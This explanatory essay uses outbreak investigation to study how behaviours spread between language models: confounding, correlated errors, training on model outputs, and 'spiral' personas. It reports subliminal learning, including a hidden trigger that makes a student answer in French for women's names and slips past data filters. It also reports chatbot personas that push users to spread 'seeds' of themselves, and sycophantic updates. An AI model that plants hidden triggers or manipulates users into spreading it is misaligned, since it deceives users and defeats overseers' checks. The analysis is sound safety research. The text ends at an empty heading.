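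People kept falling ill after the warning, and the suspect tomatoes didn't trace back to a common grower or distributor. In late June, Mody and colleagues studied customers of a Mexican-style restaurant in Texas whose salsa contained both raw tomatoes and raw jalapeños. They calculated an odds ratio for each ingredient separately, then analysed the two together, so that each ratio in effect compared people who had eaten the same amount of the other ingredient. The odds ratios below are adjusted for age and sex.

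| Ingredient | Patients who ate it | Healthy diners who ate it | Odds ratio, considered separately | Odds ratio, considered together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw tomatoes | 98% | 73% | 15 | 1.0 |
| Raw jalapeños | 96% | 40% | 24 | 25 |

Tomatoes had appeared to cause illness because people who ate them often ate jalapeños too. However, the confidence interval for the tomatoes' final odds ratio was very wide, from 0.01 to 81, because few patients had eaten one ingredient without the other.

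Another group of patients, who had eaten at a restaurant chain that made a similar salsa with canned tomatoes, gave clearer evidence. All 21 patients in the analysis had eaten the salsa, compared with 24 of 31 healthy diners. Raw jalapeños were the only ingredient the two restaurants' salsas might have had in common. Laboratories then found the outbreak strain in a jalapeño from a Texas importer, and in serrano peppers and irrigation water on a Mexican farm.

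A second national study, with nearly three times as many participants as the first, found that patients were more likely than healthy people to have eaten raw tomatoes, jalapeños and cilantro. CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Salmonella Saintpaul Infections Linked to Raw Produce* (2008) explains that the study couldn't show which was responsible because people often ate all three together. The canned tomatoes were more useful than the extra participants because they made it possible to separate the effect of jalapeños from that of raw tomatoes.

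It is less clear whether tomatoes caused any of the illnesses. In its interim report, CDC still considered them a possible source early in the outbreak. Among 75 Texas patients who fell ill before 7 June, 85% reported eating raw tomatoes and only 39% raw jalapeños. Cases also continued at a lower rate after the tomato warning. But patients could easily have overlooked the jalapeños, and the warning could have prevented illness even if the tomatoes were harmless, because people who avoided raw tomatoes would have avoided a lot of fresh salsa. The final report implicated the peppers.

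### The same mistake with language models

In a hypothetical outbreak, assistants pick up the "captain" habit from a pirate forum in their training data, but investigators suspect a set of human ratings that some companies bought to make their assistants friendlier. Companies that retrained their models in the spring tended to use a newer web crawl, which included the forum, and to buy the ratings at the same time. The ratings are therefore correlated with the habit even though they don't cause it.

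These invented figures show how many of 20 models have the habit.

| | Trained with the ratings | Trained without the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the forum | 4 of 8 | 1 of 2 |
| Not trained on the forum | 0 of 2 | 0 of 8 |
| All models | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Half of the models trained on the forum say "captain", whether or not their companies bought the ratings, and none of the other models do. The bottom row shows that models trained with the ratings are four times as likely to have the habit, but this is because a larger share of them were also trained on the forum. The ratings, like the tomatoes, are correlated with the problem without causing it.

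Whether the forum is a confounder depends on what investigators want to know. If they want to know whether the ratings caused the habit, the forum is a confounder, and they should compare models with the same exposure to it. If they want to know why several companies' models have the habit, the forum is the cause they are looking for, and they should not adjust for it because that would remove the effect they want to find.

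A similar problem arises if the suspected exposure is a base model whose developer trained it on the forum. Exposure to the forum is then part of how the base model causes the habit. If investigators compared only models with the same exposure to the forum, the base model would look harmless, even though models built on it got the habit from it.

### What models can inherit

Models from different companies can share several kinds of ancestor.

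| Shared ancestor | How it could produce "captain" in several models | What outsiders can usually learn |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawls | Several companies collect the same forum | An approximate cutoff date, but rarely a list of pages |
| AI-written text in those crawls | People post an older assistant's answers online, and companies collect them | Very little, since the pages often don't identify the author as a model |
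| A common base model | Several companies adapt the same weights | Often the base model's name, if the adapted model is also open |
| Distillation | Several developers train on the same teacher's answers | Usually only what the developer chooses to disclose |
| Bought preference data | The same raters reward a jaunty style for several customers | Very little, because such contracts are usually private |

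Distillation can also keep passing new behaviours from a teacher model to its student, so it is a route of spread as well as a form of ancestry.

Nobody outside the companies can say how much training data the leading models share. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found strikingly similar answers in models from different companies but couldn't determine the cause because the training details were proprietary. It suggests that shared data pipelines or AI-written training text may explain the similarity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the published size and architecture of open models, but these details weren't consistently available for proprietary ones. The available evidence of shared training data is therefore indirect, based on how similar the models' outputs are.

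### Shared mistakes and shared metaphors

Kim and colleagues focused on wrong answers, because two accurate models will agree on most right answers even if they are unrelated. Using existing results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, they counted how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
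|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Even unrelated models would probably agree more often than the last column shows, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their errors also tended to coincide.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models agreed on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. These effects are modest, since pairs that shared neither already agreed about 40% of the time. Most of the agreement therefore comes from something other than a shared developer or architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes.

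Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports even higher figures for forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro calculated each model's error as its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.75 and 0.74 for the other two pairs. The average was 0.77, or 0.78 without the 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

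These correlations overstate how much the models share, because both errors in each pair subtract the same outcome. Consider two forecasters who ignore the questions and choose probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If half the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.0625. The correlation between the forecasters' errors would be:

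0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.80

A correlation of 0.77 is therefore not enough to show a common origin. Calculating it separately for events that happened and events that didn't would be more informative, since subtracting the same number from every forecast doesn't change a correlation. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people answering these 568 questions.

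Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT came out, human forecasters' average bias varied between five subject areas in much the same way as the models' bias, with a correlation of 0.87. For example, both groups overestimated the probability of technology events by about 25 percentage points. The models may have learned these biases from human writing, but five subject areas are too few to be confident (p = 0.053).

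In their main analysis, Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 requests with no right answer, and each model answered every request 50 times. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured similarity on a scale where 1 means the same. Pairs of models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, whereas answers to randomly chosen, unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases in their advertisements for phone cases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our".

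Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a subject and format even when their ideas differ. Of such pairs, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues used for strong similarity. The original answers passed that threshold two to three times as often, so shared subject and format explain only part of the effect.

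Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and nobody gave the same task to people. Many people might also choose this old cliché, so it is weak evidence of which models are related, and a shared obscure metaphor would be better evidence.

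### How many independent models there are

Statisticians have a way to discount observations that tend to agree. The average of *n* independent observations, each with variance *v*, has a variance of *v* ÷ *n*. If every pair has the same correlation *r*, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average:

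effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits this formula to Kish (1965). For three models with a correlation *r* of 0.78, it gives an effective size of 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.78), or about 1.2. Adding more models wouldn't help much, because the effective size can't exceed 1 ÷ *r*, which is about 1.3 here. Spiro gives 1.3 as the effective size for three models, but that is the figure for an unlimited number of models.

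The correlation depends heavily on the task. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) asked models to sort software, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested language models as judges of other models' answers.

| Source | Task | Models | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Forecasting events | 3 | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | Identifying cryptographic software | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
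| Kohli | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Judging AI answers | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The software figure measures agreement in all answers, including correct ones, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

Kohli's study gives the best evidence that models make the same mistakes for reasons other than question difficulty. All nine models, from seven families, were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Human annotators had an effective number of 5.8 independent votes on the same items. Difficulty explained only about 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which would miss items that are hard only for language models.

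In an outbreak investigation, the relevant correlation is the one for the behaviour itself, and a figure from forecasting may be far too high or too low. An effective number of 1.2 also doesn't mean that the behaviour has only one source. It is a warning against treating a match as a remarkable coincidence. Suppose that any given model has a 10% chance of developing the "captain" habit. Two independent models would both develop it 1% of the time. If the correlation between them were 0.78, the figure would be:

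0.1 × 0.1 + 0.78 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 8%

An investigator who assumed independence would underestimate the probability of the match by a factor of eight and might look for a recent common source that didn't exist.

### Similar models without a common source

Models can also become alike because they are trained on the same task. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during pretraining. The models had three architectures, ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and were trained on either OpenWebText or the Pile.

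All the models went through similar phases. Their predictions first reflected how common each word was, then which word usually followed the previous one, then longer and longer sequences. Three simple measures explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words: a word's frequency, how often it followed the words just before it, and how close its meaning was to the rest of the context.

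This supports independent convergence, since models with different designs and datasets developed in the same order. But the support is limited because both datasets contain a lot of ordinary English, and the three measures describe very general features of the language. The study also covers only pretraining in fairly small models, and a habit like "captain" could easily come from post-training.

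Results from finished models are harder to interpret. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models using a measure that, like Cohen's kappa, removes the agreement expected by chance, and that also allows for the models' accuracy. Among models of similar accuracy from different developers, mistakes were more alike at higher levels of accuracy. The trend was stronger in models that had received instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and answers. More capable models may be converging on similar ways to solve problems, or their developers may be using similar examples.

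Knowing which models belong to the same family also isn't enough to tell whether shared training data caused their similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors in numerical estimates, and the errors of models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than those of models from different families. The paper notes that similar training text, features of the questions or mistakes in the answer key could all produce this result.

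All language models learn from human writing, so no two are completely unrelated. Investigators can only ask whether the models share something specific enough to produce the behaviour.

### Tests that separate the explanations

A good test uses models that have some of the suspected causes but not others, like the salsa made with canned tomatoes instead of fresh ones. The tests below adapt methods from the similarity studies, and nobody seems to have combined them in an outbreak investigation.

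Data cutoff dates are the easiest place to start. Suppose several models have begun saying "captain", and the suspected source is a pirate forum that opened in January 2025. A model whose training data ended in 2024 can't have learned the habit from the forum, so if that model also says "captain", the forum can't be the whole explanation. If only models with later cutoffs have the habit, the forum remains a possible source, but newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. Investigators should also check whether the published cutoff covers post-training, which may include more recent text.

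Researchers can test this more directly when a developer publishes all the text used in pretraining. Michaelov and colleagues used software that counts how often any phrase occurs in such a dataset. If a model uses "captain" and its data contain nothing like the habit, the habit must have another source. Researchers could go further and train two small models on the same corpus, one with the forum and one without it, though the result might not hold for a much larger model.

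Investigators could try a rougher version of this test on commercial models, such as the OpenAI models that often mentioned goblins. If the habit came from Tumblr and Reddit, competitors' models trained on the same sites should also have mentioned goblins more often than earlier models did. If they didn't, the websites alone would be a poor explanation.

Comparing models descended from the same base model can show when a habit arose. If the base model and all its descendants say "captain", the habit probably came from pretraining. If only the descendants trained with the bought ratings say it, the ratings are the more likely source. In a related comparison, Goel and colleagues measured how similar the mistakes were among two Falcon3 models, which have different architectures but the same developer, and models from Meta and Mistral.

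| Pair of models | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer, different architectures | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Different developers, same architecture | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |
| Different developers and architectures | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |

Before tuning, models from the same developer were the most alike, which suggests that data mattered more than architecture. After tuning, models with the same architecture were the most alike, so the after-tuning results don't clearly support Goel and colleagues' suggestion that architecture may matter less than training data and tuning. Every kind of pair became more alike after tuning, as one would expect if developers used similar examples, but the comparison involves only a few models.

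Investigators can also count only one model from each family and check whether the pattern remains. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. A weak pattern remained after controls. It disappeared whenever Ali kept just one model from each group of close relatives, but not when Ali removed the same number of other models at random.

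A lineage test uses shared mistakes as evidence of descent, much as laboratories used a genetic fingerprint to link salmonella patients. Rare fingerprints are the most informative, and laboratories had submitted only 40 samples of the Saintpaul outbreak strain to the national database in 2007. Kim and colleagues found that when two related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, the figure was 99.87%, a difference on only about four of some 3,100 questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between these two models. The models may share weights, or the leaderboard may have recorded one set of answers twice. Overlapping web text is much less likely to explain the match, because the average pair agreed only 60% of the time.

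A poorly designed test can make unrelated models look related. The largest shared pattern in Ali's data came mainly from models' preferences for certain answer letters. One small Llama model answered "A" to 81% of questions. Two models with that preference would make many of the same mistakes even if they had learned entirely different facts. Investigators should therefore move the correct answer to each position in turn. Ali also found that using the same random seed or worked examples for every question in a run could produce misleading patterns.

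Investigators can use unrelated behaviours as negative controls, which are outcomes that the suspected exposure shouldn't affect. For example, friendliness ratings shouldn't change which chemistry questions a model gets wrong, so if models trained with those ratings also make unusually similar chemistry mistakes, they probably share something else. Investigators could also compare Alder, Birch and Cedar on 50 other verbal habits. If the three assistants match on most of them, the shared "captain" habit needs no special explanation, but a specific source is more likely if they match only on "captain".

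The explanations predict different results.

| Test | Old web text shared by the models | Recently bought ratings | Independent convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff dates | Habit appears only in models trained after the text was online | Habit follows the purchase, whatever the cutoff | No consistent link with the cutoff |
| Open corpora | Removing the text removes the habit | Habit appears only after training on the ratings | Habit appears without either source |
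| Siblings from one base model | Habit is present in the base model and most descendants | Habit appears only in descendants trained on the ratings | Habit appears in descendants rewarded for a similar style |
| Lineage tests | More shared mistakes than usual, if much of the data overlaps | No unusual similarity in factual mistakes | No unusual similarity in rare mistakes |
| Unrelated behaviours | Models share other habits found in the same text | Models match mainly on what the ratings rewarded | Models match mainly where companies had similar aims |

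These predictions are tendencies. For instance, post-training can suppress a habit that a base model learned, so the habit's absence in a descendant doesn't prove that the base model lacked it. Several tests with the same result are much more convincing than one.

### An old corpus and a sudden change

Suppose Alder starts saying "captain" on 3 March while running the same snapshot as on 2 March. The old training data can't explain the timing, so the trigger must have come from another layer or from the users. The data may still explain why the trigger led to "captain" rather than "chief", and why it had the same effect on Birch and Cedar.

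The 2008 outbreak had the same structure. Americans had been eating tomatoes and jalapeños together for years, which explains why tomatoes appeared to be the cause. But the recipes hadn't changed that spring, and people fell ill because the peppers in the salsa were contaminated.

A new snapshot on 3 March could have brought in old web text for the first time, so investigators should check for new snapshots before they compare the companies' data. If Alder, Birch and Cedar all changed in the same week without new snapshots, the trigger must have reached all three that week. It could be a joke that users were pasting into their prompts, or a web page that all three assistants found when they searched.

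## Spread between models and users

Alder, Birch and Cedar might also share the "captain" habit because it passed from one to the next when companies trained models on other models' answers. This would be propagated spread, in which existing cases cause new ones. If several companies train models on Alder's answers, Alder is a common source, like a contaminated dish shared by several diners. The spread becomes propagated if companies then train further models on those models' answers.

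A behaviour could spread by at least four routes. The times in the table are rough guesses.

| Route | How "captain" would travel | Time for one generation |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse in training | A company trains its next model on its current model's answers | Weeks or months |
| Distillation | A developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher | Weeks or months |
| Text posted online | Users post Alder's answers, and companies later collect them | Many months |
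| Prompts passed between users | Someone shares a prompt that makes chatbots talk like pirates, and others paste it into their own chats | Minutes or days |

OpenAI thinks reuse in training helped pass on the goblin habit. Shared prompts, by contrast, don't change a model's weights, so they can spread quickly between unrelated products. Their effect ends with the conversation unless a memory feature or the user preserves it.

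### A toy model of spread through training

A simple model shows when a habit would grow from one generation of a product to the next. Let *x* be the present rate of the behaviour and *s* the share of the next model's training data that the present model wrote. The amplification, *a*, is how many times as common the behaviour becomes when a new model learns from that text. The background rate, *b*, is what a model would learn from the rest of the data. Then:

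next rate = *s* × *a* × *x* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Suppose that *b* is 1 case per 1,000 responses, *s* is 0.3, and the product starts at the background rate. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Generation | *a* = 1 | *a* = 2 | *a* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 2.98 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.59 | 4.28 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.65 | 5.83 |
| Eventually | 1.00 | 1.75 | No limit |

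The rate settles when the next rate equals the present one, at (1 − *s*) × *b* ÷ (1 − *s* × *a*). For *a* = 2, this is 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75. For *a* = 4, *s* × *a* is 1.2, so the rate never settles.

The product *s* × *a* corresponds to the reproduction number in epidemiology, the average number of new cases that each case causes. The habit grows on its own if the product is above 1, and below 1 it would die out if the background text did not keep reintroducing it, as travellers can keep bringing a disease into a country where it can't sustain itself. With *a* = 2, the habit grows on its own only if the model writes more than half of the training data, but with *a* = 4 the model needs to write only more than a quarter. A rise over a few generations doesn't show that the reproduction number is above 1, because the values in the column for *a* = 2 also rise at first.

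The growth in this model can't continue indefinitely, because no rate can exceed 1,000 cases per 1,000 responses. The amplification, *a*, can also change. If people find "captain" funny and post those answers more often than others, the collected text will overrepresent them and *a* will rise. A company that notices the habit and filters it out lowers *a*. The model also assumes that all model-written data come from the latest generation, but companies may keep older text. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites work in which keeping old data when adding new data prevented the collapse in quality that repeated training can cause. It also cites an experiment in which models trained on each other's outputs became more alike, an effect that a formula for a single product can't describe.

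Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, treats collections of data and AI models as two populations that infect each other. In Wang's model, the reproduction number is:

√[(data infection rate × model infection rate) ÷ (data removal rate × model removal rate)]

The removal rates cover cleaning or retraining as well as retirement. The square root appears because a full cycle takes contamination from models to data and back. Three scenarios give reproduction numbers of 1.10, 2.62 and 6.63, but Wang calls them illustrative, and the inputs are rough. For example, the data infection rate comes from six estimates of how much online text AI wrote. "Infected" means containing enough AI-written text to reduce quality, so a reproduction number above 1 would not show that any particular habit, such as "captain", was spreading.

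### What happens when models train on their own answers

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, measured something close to the amplification. They gave a model one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or flattery, and had it write training examples. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those examples, had that copy write the next set, and repeated the process.

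The traits mostly stayed the same or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification, which the researchers defined as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale by the fourth cycle or later. Amplification was also sensitive to small changes in the setup. In one setting, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started with 24 examples but almost vanished when they started with 26.

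These results suggest that *a* is usually about 1 or less. If *a* were 1 and *s* were 0.3, any excess over the background rate would shrink by 70% with each generation. However, Roe and colleagues trained fairly small models on far less text than a company uses in pretraining.

Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, gave a different result. Roe and colleagues treated the latest model's answers as better than the original model's and continued training the same weights in each cycle. Traits reliably grew, but the growth mostly disappeared when they restarted from the original weights each time. The toy model misses this effect because it has no term for habits already in the weights. A company that keeps updating one model with ratings from users who like its current manner would therefore have more reason to worry than one that starts afresh.

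### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Alder's company might try to stop the spread by deleting every answer that contains "captain" before reusing the rest. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that this might not work. They called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
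2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. Train a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

Student models often acquired the teacher's preference. Training on any list of numbers might change a model's answers, so researchers also train a control student on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

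Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found that its size varied widely between models and traits. Students based on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as their favourite politician in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Trump, compared with 0.06% for control students. But Qwen students trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name that animal. Another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect for any trait.

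An investigator probably couldn't find the trait by reading the training data. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-preferring teacher model's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance.

More complicated behaviours can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on numbers the teacher generated then answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none of those with men's names. A test that used only men's names would have missed the behaviour.

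Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of adjustable weights to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of answers under the system prompt it was trained with, but in only 13% without a system prompt. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer after training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't be essential.

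### Which products could pass on a trait

Dubiński and colleagues recount that in the original experiments, a preference for owls passed between models built on the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A plausible explanation is that giving the teacher the trait moves it in a certain direction from the shared starting point, and training the student to imitate any of the teacher's answers, even numbers, moves it the same way. In a model with different internals, those numbers would have no connection with owls.

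Tang and colleagues tested this by varying what small teacher and student models had in common. In the table, a run is successful if the student favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives the median increase in the probability that the student gave to the animal, compared with a matched control.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase in successful runs |
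|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared base, but it is much weaker. The last column overstates the effect for unrelated pairs because it leaves out their many unsuccessful runs.

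Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. A preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the preference is partly visible in this signal, which includes the teacher's probability for the word "bear" even where the text doesn't mention bears. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from a similar signal, almost nothing passed from a smaller model to a larger one.

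*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can also pass between models when the teacher answers a wide range of questions instead of listing numbers. This suggests the following rough ranking for an investigator if the company has already deleted every answer containing "captain".

| Product trained on Alder's other answers | Risk of acquiring the habit |
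|---|---|
| Alder's next version, on the same base model | Highest |
| Another company's product on the same open base model | High |
| A product on a different base, trained on Alder's token probabilities | Moderate, if the probabilities for "captain" are still included |
| A product on a different base, trained on Alder's written answers | Low, and probably lowest for narrow data such as numbers |

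If the company hadn't deleted those answers, any of these products could learn the habit by copying them. So if Birch has a different base model and picks up "captain" from supposedly filtered data, the investigator should check the filter before suspecting subliminal learning.

### Spiral personas as an outbreak

The most discussed example of possible spread through prompts is the set of chatbot personas described in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025). These personas claim to have awakened, talk about spirals and recursion, and encourage their users to post about them. Users share "seeds", which are short prompts meant to bring out such a persona in another chat, and "spores", which are descriptions meant to restore a particular persona.

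Lopez searched hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, and recorded 115 cases. Lopez found almost nothing like the full pattern before January 2025, then a few cases, then a sudden rise at the start of April. Most cases began with GPT-4o. Lopez considered three changes to ChatGPT as possible causes.

| Suspected exposure | Timing | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Update of 27 March | A few days before the rise | Best, since users described personas emerging over a few days |
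| Memory of past chats, 10 April | More than a week after the rise began | Poor as the trigger, but memory could have kept personas going |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update, late April | About three weeks after the rise began | Too late to be the trigger, though it could have added cases |

Lopez reaches much the same conclusion and considers the March update the main cause. Lopez dates the sycophantic release to 28 April, the day OpenAI began withdrawing it. The correct date is 24 April, which is still too late for that release to be the main cause.

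The onset dates are not reliable enough for this comparison. According to Lopez, users typically introduced their personas on Reddit in May and reported afterwards that the awakening had happened in April. People recalling a date a month later may easily be wrong by a week, which is most of the gap between the start of the rise and the release of the memory feature. The evidence against the late-April update is stronger because that gap is longer.

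One case doesn't fit any of the three exposures. Lopez mentions a user who seems to have used only DeepSeek, starting at the beginning of April, so no change to ChatGPT could have caused this case directly. The user might have found a seed online, or it might be a coincidence, but an investigator would want to interview this person first.

The end of the outbreak is also unclear. Lopez reports that the phenomenon cooled noticeably in August and attributes this to OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o on 7 August. But GPT-4o returned within days, and some new cases appeared after its retirement. In a comment below the post, Lopez gave the impression that cases were still increasing, but more slowly.

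### Missing denominators and a Reddit sample

Lopez guesses, without much confidence, that there were between 2,000 and 10,000 cases in total. Lopez cites roughly 800 million ChatGPT users, so the rate would be between one in 400,000 and one in 80,000. There is no monthly figure for how many people use GPT-4o for long personal conversations, so we can't tell whether the April rise in cases was a rise in the rate.

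The claim that most cases began with GPT-4o also needs a denominator. Lopez cites an estimate that GPT-4o handled 65% of ChatGPT queries. If 65% of ChatGPT cases had also begun with it, it would have been no riskier per query than the other models. If 95% had, its rate of cases per query would have been about 10 times theirs, or (95 ÷ 65) ÷ (5 ÷ 35). Lopez says only "the vast majority", so GPT-4o was probably riskier, but we don't know by how much.

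A more basic problem is that the Reddit sample leaves out users who never posted, and most people post little or nothing online. If only one persona in a hundred persuaded its user to post, a search of Reddit would find that one and miss the other 99, making it seem that these personas nearly always promote their own spread. Lopez calls an interest in mysticism one of the strongest predictors, but there was no comparison group, and accounts were identified as cases partly because of their mystical talk.

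Publicity could also have shaped the onset curve by prompting people with older personas to post for the first time. Lopez estimates that perhaps 30% of the accounts were new. New accounts have no record of what their owners were doing earlier, so it is harder to rule out that the habit was older and had only become visible.

An anonymised line listing would help with some of this. One commenter asked Lopez for a table of the dates, subreddits and features of each case so that others could check the pattern.

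### Whether prompts carry the persona

Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT running GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of the right sort. A commenter who had developed mystical beliefs while using chatbots reported that a short text restored the same persona in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. Reasoning models tended to drop the persona.

These reports show that a prompt can bring out a spiral persona in several models, but not how much of the persona was in the prompt. Another commenter pasted text from a random generator of New Age phrases into two models and got more mystical talk in reply. A comment below Lopez's post makes a useful comparison to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A prion passes on little information, because the other protein could already take that shape. A seed might likewise trigger a persona that the model already tended to produce.

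There is some evidence for such a tendency. Lopez compares spiral personas with the "spiritual bliss" that Anthropic reported in conversations between copies of its Claude models. A commenter pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was unlikely to have learned from text written after January 2025, so it probably didn't pick up the theme from the posts of that April. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) adds that models train on largely overlapping text, so similar language in different models isn't independent evidence. On this view, spiral personas have a common origin, and something in the spring of 2025 made them more common.

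Lopez also has doubts about transmission. Many of the subreddits had about ten subscribers and almost no votes, and their creators were mainly interested in their own AI. Some users were upset to find that other people had the same "insights" they had thought were their own, which one would expect if the ideas had arisen separately.

A rough calculation shows how hard it would be for seeds to sustain an outbreak through such small groups. If each affected user posts one seed to ten readers, and a seed works half the time, more than two of the ten readers would have to try it for each case to cause more than one new case on average. Some users posted in many places and may have reached many more readers, but nobody has measured how many readers tried a seed.

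### Parasites, mirrors and believers

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas argues that the parasite is the pattern of information that gets copied, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind while being part of a pattern that spreads aggressively.

Biologists expect a parasite's harmfulness to depend partly on how it spreads. One that needs a long relationship with its host does badly if it disables the host too soon. Douglas expects personas in long private relationships to become fairly harmless, and those that spread through posts or training data to be able to do more damage. This leads to four predictions:

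1. Distinct strains will appear, each suited to one route of transmission.
2. Features that help transmission, such as asking users to share seeds, will become common to all strains, while decorative ones such as spirals will change.
3. If companies suppress the personas, versions that evade suppression will appear within months.
4. Very mild and very harmful cases will both persist, with fewer in between.

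Douglas wrote that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. Personas that mixed several routes would also count against the parasite theory. It is now late 2026, but testing the prediction would require dated cases sorted by route, which Lopez's post doesn't include. Different strains would also be weaker support for the theory than they seem, because lonely people and conspiracy theorists want different things from a chatbot and might bring out different personas without any competition between strains.

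One critic replied that language models don't evolve by natural selection, because companies train them and copy their weights without errors. This is true of the weights, but Douglas's parasite is a pattern of text, and people can change a prompt when they pass it on. Another critic argued that training rewarded the model for spiritual talk because it kept certain users engaged, and that the seeds were only "window-dressing". As evidence, this critic said that new cases at scale seemed to end with GPT-4o. But withdrawing GPT-4o would have stopped the outbreak whether the model was its source or merely the one most susceptible to seeds.

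Other critics put more weight on the users. One commenter on Lopez's post called the chatbot a "convex mirror" that enlarges ideas people already have. Lopez's observations give this some support, because the few personas that opposed spiral beliefs seemed to reflect their users' views. But mirroring alone doesn't easily explain why people with such different backgrounds ended up with the same symbols, unless the model also tended to use them. Another commenter suggested that users spread these texts because they believe a conscious being needs their help. That could well be their motive, but it is compatible with transmission, since people also spread religions because they believe in them.

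### Separating transmission from a common source

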